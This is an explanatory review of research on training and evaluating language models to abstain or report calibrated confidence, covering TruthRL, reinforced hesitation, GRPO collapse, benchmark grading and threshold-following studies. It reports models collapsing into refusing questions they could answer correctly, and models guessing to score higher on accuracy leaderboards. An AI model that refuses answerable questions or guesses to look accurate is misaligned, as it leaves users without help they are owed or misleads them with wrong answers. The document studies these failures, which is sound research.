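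Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although they could check only the final answer. One version scored the product of these confidences, which allows a model to be overconfident about every step. For example, ten steps at 80 percent confidence give a product of 11 percent, which may be reasonable for a wrong solution even though 80 percent is too high for its faulty steps. Scoring only the lowest confidence worked better because it pushes the model to identify the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, calibration error on BeyondAIME fell from 0.456 before training to 0.311 with the product and 0.258 with the minimum.

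### Rewarding abstention itself

Other researchers let the model abstain during training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with and without retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

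| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with TruthRL instead of the correctness reward led to about 20 fewer mistakes and about 4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, a much better trade-off than R-Tuning's on ParaRel. On a subset of questions so hard that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5 percent of the time.

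Abstention learned through rewards also carried over to new tasks better than abstention learned from examples. Wei and colleagues tested the CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their version of R-Tuning abstained on 91 percent of the problems and solved 2 percent, while TruthRL abstained on 3 percent and solved 85 percent.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels to the reward. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if all were wrong. Abstaining on those questions then earned a full point. This made the results slightly worse on average, which they attribute to the labels no longer matching what the model could answer.

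To assess calibration, Wei and colleagues grouped responses by the model's confidence and found fewer wrong answers among the confident responses after training. They did not report a calibration error. The comparison can't settle whether calibration improved, because a model that abstains more after training would give fewer wrong answers at a given confidence even if its confidence had become no more accurate.

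In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty and trained a separate model for each value, a method they call reinforced hesitation. Their main test used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, each with five to seven characters.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, fewer than 2 percent of its responses were wrong, and it abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

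The results were similar but less pronounced for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent of all responses and increased abstention from almost nothing to 34 percent. Accuracy on the problems the model answered rose from 88.6 to 95.8 percent. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when it is more than 91 percent confident, so 95.8 percent accuracy is plausible for a model that follows this rule. But average accuracy can't show whether the model abstained on the right problems, and the paper doesn't report calibration error.

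Mohamadi and colleagues also trained an RLCR-style model on MATH and withheld its low-confidence answers. The models trained with fixed penalties matched it when the scoring didn't penalize mistakes and scored higher when mistakes were heavily penalized. Two rewards with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce different models, perhaps because training for a single threshold can focus on getting that decision right.

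*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) addresses questions that have no answer, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the model's reward depends on whether the question has an answer.

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
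| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples and then trained it with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30 percent of questions had no answer. On their own test, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9 to 68 percent, and the share that it declined with a correct explanation of the problem rose from under 1 to 55 percent. It answered 57 percent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 49, and declined 20 percent of them, up from 19.

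Much of this improvement did not require reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning alone, the model declined 52 percent of the unanswerable questions. The untrained model declined 59 percent when its prompt contained five worked examples, though it also declined more of the answerable questions.

Abstain-R1's reward would be unsuitable for teaching a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. Suppose the model knows that a person has a birthday but has never learned the date. A wrong date earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so guessing is always better. The penalty is useful because without it the model declined 36 percent of the answerable questions. But the reward teaches the model to detect faulty questions, not to judge whether its own answer is likely to be right. Liang and colleagues use the term "calibrated abstention", but they measure rates of refusal and correct explanation,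 not calibration error.

None of these three papers shows whether rewarding abstention improved or harmed correctness calibration. The direct measurements come from methods that reward stated confidence, where calibration improved considerably.

### One model for every threshold

A developer might prefer a single model that adjusts to whatever threshold the user states. Wu and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to train one by drawing a random threshold for each training question, stating it in the prompt and applying the matching penalty for wrong answers. After up to 60 training steps with GRPO, the model abstained about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. It abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where mistakes carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 100 percent.

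Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to noise, because the best response to the same question changes with the threshold. The penalty, t/(1 − t), may also contribute, because its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is infinite. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold in the prompt therefore gets the highest average reward by never answering. GRPO reduces this effect by rescaling rewards, but training still pushes the model somewhat towards abstaining on every question. The averaged reward avoids both problems because it scores each response at all thresholds at once and no penalty is larger than 1.

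Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH with a single model that saw penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 in its prompts. It abstained more when the penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly better, which suggests that the first model treated the changing penalties largely as noise.

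### Do answer rates respond to the reward?

Training a new model with a different reward does not reliably change how often it answers either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* reports an attempt to vary TruthRL's coverage by changing the reward for abstaining, while a correct answer still earned 1 point and a mistake −1. Wei and colleagues had already run the same test. If an abstention earns r points, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

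| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Coverage in the original paper, CRAG | Later test, TriviaQA | Later test, Natural Questions | Later test, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 85% | 74% | 52% | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 73% | 51% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 66% | 73% | 47% | 23% |

In the original paper, coverage fell steadily as abstaining became more rewarding. In the later test, it hardly changed on TriviaQA and rose slightly on PopQA, although it should have fallen on both. The columns for the later test show Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the test covered three models on three datasets, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. The original result used Llama with retrieved documents and the later ones used no documents, which may explain some of the disagreement.

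When the experiment was extended to a wider range of rewards, the share of questions the models answered changed abruptly. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a mistake, they answered nearly everything. At −0.9, they answered far fewer questions, even though answering still had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 5 percent. Raising the reward further, as far as 0, made little difference.

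The later paper cites Che and colleagues and Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, as recent studies that found the same collapse into a narrow, conservative range. Those two studies describe failures that are related to this collapse but not quite the same.

Zeng and colleagues found that abstention rates went to one extreme or the other. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a mistake and a fixed reward of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for expressing uncertainty. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B expressed uncertainty almost 0 percent of the time at all three rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, did so 100 percent of the time when the reward was 0.5 or more.

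They blame what they call advantage bias. GRPO reinforces a response only if it scores above its group's average, so training discourages abstention when most answers in the group are right and encourages it when most are wrong. This is less clearly a fault than they suggest. If six out of seven answers to a question are right, a model with a threshold of 50 percent should answer it, and training ought to discourage abstention there. It is also unsurprising that Llama mostly abstained, since it had solved only 19 percent of the test problems on average.

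Qwen's behaviour is stronger evidence of a failure. With a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, it should have answered only when it had more than an 80 percent chance of being right. On the Minerva test set, it rarely abstained, even though only 48 percent of its answers were correct.

Zeng and colleagues' remedy is to score answers and abstentions separately and to adjust the reward for abstaining according to how many responses in the group are right, wrong and uncertain. On mathematics, this raised Llama's accuracy on the problems it answered from 19 to 28 percent without a collapse. But an adjustable reward no longer corresponds to a fixed penalty for a mistake, so a user can't tell what confidence threshold for answering the model has learned.

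### Why a model may stop answering

Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for complete collapse. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a, and let v be the log odds of answering. Training changes v at a rate proportional to

a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)p − λ, is the expected score from answering. The last part comes from the penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose log odds were v₀. Developers rely on this penalty to pull the model back if training goes too far. But the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both parts, and it is almost zero once the model has nearly stopped answering, so neither the reward nor the penalty can quickly get the model to answer again.

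This is harmless if each question has its own parameters, because training then reduces answering only on the questions that the model should decline. In a real model, questions share parameters. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of being right on half the questions and a 20 percent chance on the rest, and that a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 4.5. Answering an easy question is worth 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one is worth −3.4. The hard questions therefore have a much larger effect on training, and part of that effect is to reduce the model's general tendency to answer, so it stops answering the easy questions too. Meanwhile, its average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress on the training curve.

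To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions on which a model that always answered would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. The researchers measured its behaviour on 500 other questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering these questions fell from almost 100 percent to less than 1 percent. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions, and the model kept answering.

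The collapse can be temporary. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but started again after more than 6,000 steps. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a faster recovery with a penalty of 10. Their puzzle model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97 percent around step 80 and returned to 10 percent by step 300.

This mechanism doesn't explain why coverage would settle at the same intermediate level for different rewards. Another of Che and colleagues' results fits that pattern better. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model abstains in seven out of eight responses and gives a wrong answer in the eighth. Whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, the wrong answer's rescaled score is −√7, or about −2.65. A right answer in its place would have a rescaled score of +2.65. When answers are rare, GRPO therefore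 removes the effect of the penalty's size, and the model learns to answer when it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

The same arithmetic applies to TruthRL's reward for abstaining. Any value between −1 and 1 leaves a lone right answer above the group average and a lone wrong answer equally far below it. At exactly −1, a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so nothing discourages guessing. This matches the abrupt step between −1 and −0.9 and the flat stretch after it, although nobody has tested whether the rescaling caused them. Mohamadi and colleagues' work on reinforced hesitation provides some indirect support. For their logic puzzles, they used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, and different penalties produced different models. Wei and colleagues' original results are harder to reconcile with this explanation,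 because their training used the division and coverage still changed with the reward.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program then applies the confidence threshold for abstaining. The model earns 2 points for a correct answer, plus a Brier score for its confidence. Under this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent, its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22, and its coverage rose from 47 to about 80 percent. The confidence came from a linear readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way would state its confidence accurately in words.

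## Do current models abstain when they should, and how is that measured?

Developers may penalise mistakes during training, but most of the popular tests they use to compare finished models with rivals do not. These tests mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" (IDK) the same zero as a mistake, so abstaining is never the best response, however unlikely a guess is to be right.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model doesn't know which answer key the examiner holds, but gives each possible key some probability. Every key marks at least one response as correct, so the chances of being right, added up over all plausible responses, total at least 1. At least one response therefore has a chance above zero, and giving it has a positive expected score. For a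 birthday about which the model knows nothing, a guess has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the factual questions in SimpleQA, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction never to abstain.

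| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate in the first comparison, although it makes more than three times as many mistakes. It is less accurate in the second, so its lead came from guessing more often. The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it had to answer about 62 more questions in every 100, its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9 percent of the extra questions right, compared with 43 percent of those it answered when it could abstain.

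Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this kind of grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam rank models on their own. Nine of the ten tests used by these leaderboards gave no credit for IDK. The nine ranged from multiple-choice science questions to software repairs that have to pass automatic checks.

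The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so it may reward guessing too.

Ten tests are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM's much larger collection includes questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer, but these are not on its flagship leaderboard. Google and OpenAI both publish scores on several of the ten, which suggests that developers care about them. Kalai and colleagues infer that new hallucination tests will achieve little as long as the main tests reward guessing. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much leaderboards influence training.

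### Stating the threshold in the question

They propose adding the stated thresholds and penalties of behavioural calibration to the main tests. Some school and university entrance exams have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but usually without stating the penalty in the question. The model then has no way to adjust its caution to the penalty. If it answers whenever it is at least 50 percent confident, it will score well under one penalty and badly under another. If the question states the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can get the best score at every threshold.

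The 2026 version of the proposal calls such questions "open rubrics" and usually describes the rule as a reward. If abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit for a correct answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. With a threshold of zero, the model should give its best guess, so the question becomes an ordinary accuracy test.

Asking the same questions at several thresholds tests behavioural calibration. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions at a threshold of 50 percent and gets 50 right. At 75 percent it answers 40 of the same questions and gets 38 right. Of the 20 answers it dropped, 12 were right, and that rate of 60 percent lies between the two thresholds, as it should. If the model had dropped 20 answers at random, about 83 percent of them would have been right, so they would have been worth giving even at the higher threshold.

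Moon adds a check that needs no answer key. If a model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Passing this check doesn't show that a model abstains when it should, since a model that declines everything also passes.

### Why different measures rank models differently

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers every question with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right. Model B abstains on 40 questions, gives 50 right answers with 95 percent confidence, and gives 10 wrong answers with 85 percent confidence.

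| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers / all questions) | 60% | 50% | A |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers / all questions) | 40% | 10% | B |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | A |
| ECE on answers given | 0 | 0.18 | A |
| AUROC on answers given | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Score if a mistake loses 1 point | 20 | 40 | B |
| Score if a mistake loses ¼ point | 50 | 47.5 | A |

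A scores better on accuracy and coverage because neither penalises mistakes, and B scores better on hallucination rate because right answers don't improve it. A has a perfect ECE only because its confidence always equals its average accuracy. B's confidence is badly calibrated but perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, which only AUROC measures. The scores with a penalty count both right and wrong answers, and A does better on them if a mistake loses less than a third of a point.

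None of these measures shows whether B declined the right 40 questions. An examiner can tell only by finding out what B would have answered.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this in two stages. The model first answers or abstains, and is then prompted for its best guess on every question it declined. The score is the share of would-be mistakes that the model declined minus the share of would-be correct answers that it declined. If B's forced guesses were right on 10 of the 40 questions it declined, then it declined 30 of 40 would-be mistakes and 10 of 60 would-be correct answers, for a score of 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58. A model that declines exactly the questions it would get wrong scores 1, and one that abstains always, never or at random scores 0.

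### Abstaining more or abstaining on the right questions

Zong and colleagues used this measure to compare several ways of prompting a model to abstain. In their own prompt, they ask the model for its confidence and tell it that it will get 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a mistake and 0.4 for abstaining. They also give it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which contains many questions about obscure people and things.

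| Method | Coverage | Wrong, among answers given | Would-be mistakes declined | Would-be correct answers declined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Prompt to say IDK when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% | 0.35 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% | 0.48 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% | 0.44 |

The simple IDK prompt made the model decline more than half of the questions it would have got right, yet it would look like the best choice if judged only by the share of answers that were wrong. The same prompt made Llama-3-8B, a small open model, abstain on 99.8 percent of questions.

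I-CALM led to better-chosen abstentions than the IDK prompt, but on GPT-5 mini a simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM beat the best alternative with the same coverage by an average of 28.7 percent across three models. Most of that average comes from Llama, where the difference rose from 0.28 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.38 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

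Removing the request for confidence from the prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56 to 25 percent and the difference from 0.44 to 0.30. The model declined many more questions but was worse at choosing which ones to decline.

Stated confidence was also better calibrated with I-CALM than with the cut-off method on all three models. On GPT-5 mini, the ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.10. This figure includes the forced guesses, so the improvement cannot come from leaving out the hardest questions. Better-placed abstention and better correctness calibration therefore occurred together, but I-CALM changes only the prompt, so the result is not evidence about training.

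### How the leading models do

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, without web search or any instruction about guessing. Their published scores imply the following results, to within a point or two. The last two columns show the score when each mistake loses one point, first without an instruction about guessing and then with a prompt that states the matching 50 percent confidence threshold.

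| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, but it answered so many more questions correctly than the other models that it also made the fewest mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy and abstained by far the most. When it was instructed to always guess, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent, which suggests it would have got roughly a quarter of its declined questions right, compared with 55 percent of those it answered. If a model should answer only when it is at least 50 percent likely to be right, declining those questions was reasonable on average. The test used each model's default settings and did not equalise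 costs, so it was not a controlled comparison. Newer versions of most of these models have since been released.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany its models, now count right, wrong and uncertain answers separately. The main measure for factual questions is the net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. The models answered them without web search. Mythos Preview got 60.1 percent right and was unsure on 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent wrong and a net score of about 33. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41 percent right.

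Newer models do not necessarily abstain more. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which was out by September 2026, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so it would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard. But its net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, is slightly lower because the added wrong answers slightly outnumber the added right ones.

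These reports contain much less about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the source of the well-known plot, did include calibration results, but later releases did not. So for most leading models, we can't tell from the developers' own reports whether calibration has improved or worsened as abstention has improved.

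The questions in these tests all have answers, whereas *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has none. According to its subtitle, reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions". Like *Abstain-R1*, it concerns faulty questions rather than gaps in a model's knowledge, so a model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Do models respond to the stated stakes?

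Kalai and colleagues report that the four leading models generally abstained more as the threshold in the prompt rose, with one exception. But they did not abstain nearly enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at 75 percent means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right.

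The models did not use all the useful information they had. Each model's score at the 50 percent threshold improved when it generated two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. GPT-5's score rose from 18 to 30.

I-CALM's payoffs had a similarly limited effect. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a mistake and 0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only when it is more than 70 percent likely to be right. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5 percent of the questions it answered. It earned an average of about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by abstaining every time. Gemini and Llama also scored below 0.40. Zong and colleagues then raised the penalty for a mistake to 100 points, which should have made the model abstain on almost every question, but it made little difference. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect.

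Moon's November 2026 study examines separately whether a stated rule makes a model more willing to abstain and whether it makes the model apply the threshold. It covers four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon tested versions that the developers had released from three stages of each model's post-training, 12 versions in total. Moon asked them short factual questions using Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without an extra instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

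| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line made the models abstain far more often, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less at a threshold of 90 percent than at 50 percent. Small changes in the rule's wording mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained 35 percent of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10 percent with another.

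Moon's check for reversals suggests that the jump from 20 to 91 percent doesn't show models following the scoring rule, though an evaluator who tried only one threshold could easily think it did. Without the extra line, the models declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and one model did so on 40 percent. At the 75 percent threshold, all 12 models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

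A model might ignore the threshold because it cannot estimate how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon showed the models their own answers, gave them the probability that each was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when these two decided whether to answer without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

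Moon then had a program, rather than the 12 small models themselves, decide whether to abstain. The program applied the threshold to each model's calibrated judgement of its own answer, as Terven and colleagues' filter did.

| Threshold | Coverage with the extra line | Coverage with the program | Right, among the program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% |
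| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% |

The program's coverage necessarily changed with the threshold. Its advantage in points was clear at 50 percent, uncertain at 75 and small at 90. The program also needed graded answers to similar questions. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied them to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the program scored worse at the 75 percent threshold than it would have by always abstaining.

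Training a model to use the threshold only partly worked. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples with stated thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. The model answered 31 percent of questions at a threshold of 50 percent, but only 17 percent at 30, when it should have answered more, and 4 percent at 60. It had not seen the thresholds of 30 and 60 in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer more than 90 percent of questions at a threshold of 75 percent, where they had answered 5 percent or fewer. Training on two thresholds worked better for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the unseen threshold of 75 percent than it would have by always abstaining.

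Moon's main results come from small models and short factual questions, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the threshold. But both studies found models that would have scored higher if they had declined every question, so a high abstention rate, or one that rises with the stakes, is weak evidence of behavioural calibration.

The 12 models also show how abstention and calibration changed during post-training. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, all four models became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 9 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. Yet all four scored better under the stated scoring rule. Most of the added overconfidence came from a uniform sharpening of the probabilities. When Moon corrected each version with a single temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens all of a model's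 probabilities together, the two stages had almost the same calibration error.

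## Why might prediction and generation need different objectives?

With Moon's program for withholding answers, the model estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and the program decided whether to give it. Some researchers want to build a similar division into training, with one objective for predicting and another for choosing what to write.

One model can be trained on different objectives for prediction and generation. Most developers already train the same model with two losses in turn, cross-entropy in pretraining and a reward in post-training. A developer could also give one model two outputs, an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and train each with its own objective. A third option is to build two models, but the reasons for using two losses may not justify doing so.

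### Probabilities and choices

In decision theory, a good choice depends on how likely each outcome is and on how good or bad it would be, which is its utility. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility:

Σ P(outcome) × U(action, outcome)

A rain forecast should match the frequency of rain, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should minimize the expected trouble. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of trouble, and getting soaked is 5. On such days, always carrying the umbrella means 1 unit of trouble a day, and never carrying it means 1.5 on average. Carrying it on a random 30 percent of those days, to match the forecast, means 1.35 on average. If getting soaked is only 2 units of trouble, the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home, which means 0.6 on average.

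Kalai and Vempala also write that prediction and generation "have different desiderata". A commenter on *Dream, Truth, & Good*, a 2025 blog post by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, goes further and suggests using two models. One would learn how probable each text is. The other would learn its "shouldness", defined as its probability multiplied by its expected utility, so dividing shouldness by probability gives the utility. The commenter also notes that a system that searches for the highest ratio may settle on very improbable texts. If the first model's estimate of a rare text's probability is ten times too low, the calculated utility will be ten times too high.

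The decision-theoretic argument shows that a model can't use how often it gives each answer both to report its probabilities honestly and to choose well. Doing both doesn't require a second model, because one model can give its best answer and state a probability next to it.

A model's confidence is more useful for deciding when to abstain if it separates right answers from wrong ones well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 percent of questions right and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers too. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28 percent of them. That share falls below 5 percent only at an AUROC of about 0.95. The published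 AUROCs they reviewed for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

Yona and colleagues therefore want models to hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Their standard, "faithful uncertainty", requires the wording to match how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is easier to achieve than calibration against the truth because it depends only on the model itself. But a model that makes the same mistake every time meets the standard by sounding certain. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

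### Plausible text and true statements

A model that predicts text well has to spread its probability over many continuations, as with the invented lunch at Salumeria. Being cautious makes it a worse predictor. In the birthday world, people give a date 90 percent of the time and otherwise say "I don't know". The table compares two models' predictions for an unfamiliar person. One matches these rates, and the other abstains 99 percent of the time. Both spread their remaining probability evenly over the 365 dates.

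| Model | Log loss on what people write | Average score if a mistake loses 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a date 90% of the time | 5.63 | −0.90 |
| Gives a date 1% of the time | 9.46 | −0.01 |

The first model predicts much better than the second but is a much worse source of information. No single set of probabilities for these responses is best in both columns, so a developer who wants truthful answers has to change the loss, the training text or how the model is used.

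Developers might hope to keep the predictive objective by asking the model to imitate a reliable author. Demski proposes a similar approach, in which a single network would learn a vector, a list of numbers, for each author during pretraining. Developers would then train one artificial author to be truthful and another to be helpful and harmless, while preserving the network's ability to imitate everyone else. Demski argues that current post-training mixes these jobs and damages the model's ability to continue text.

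A commenter objects that imitating a very knowledgeable author would lead to more hallucination. If someone asks "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?", a model trained to predict an omniscient writer's answer will predict a number, because that writer would know. The model needs to imitate an author who knows exactly what the model knows. That seems right, and it means that training has to include information about the model itself, which text by other people doesn't contain.

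*Why do LLMs hallucinate*, another forum post, draws the same conclusion. A base model can infer that nobody knows who will be president of Russia in 2080. But its training objective doesn't lead it to check whether it recognises the name of an obscure trapeze artist before continuing a text about her. Developers must therefore change that objective if they want the model to say "I don't know" consistently.

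This is an argument for using separate losses for prediction and generation. Kalai and colleagues largely agree. They propose to stop scoring "I don't know" the same as a mistake, a change that doesn't require a second model.

### Valid outputs and the full range of them

A similar conflict arises in another line of theory, which doesn't use probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all grammatical sentences. Both players know an infinite list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly picks one, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must guess a string in K that the adversary hasn't yet shown. It gets no feedback on its guesses.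 It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can succeed for every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that success is impossible for most interesting lists in the older problem of identification, where the algorithm has to name K.

Part of an example from their paper shows why the two problems differ. Suppose one candidate is all the integers, and the others are the integers from 0 up, from −1 up, from −2 up and so on. Once the adversary has shown every number from −5 to 40, the algorithm can safely output 41, then 42, because every candidate contains them, but it can't safely name K. The adversary keeps listing numbers from −5 up until the algorithm guesses "from −5 up", which it eventually must because that could be the answer. The adversary then reveals −6 and continues until the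 guess becomes "from −6 up", and so on forever. Every integer is eventually listed, but the algorithm never settles on "all the integers".

The algorithm that outputs 41, 42 and 43 is always right but never produces a negative number, so it has validity without breadth. The general algorithm has the same limitation. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, it keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far along the sequence. Once K is in the sequence, every later candidate lies inside K, so the output is valid but may come from only a small part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether any algorithm could avoid both.

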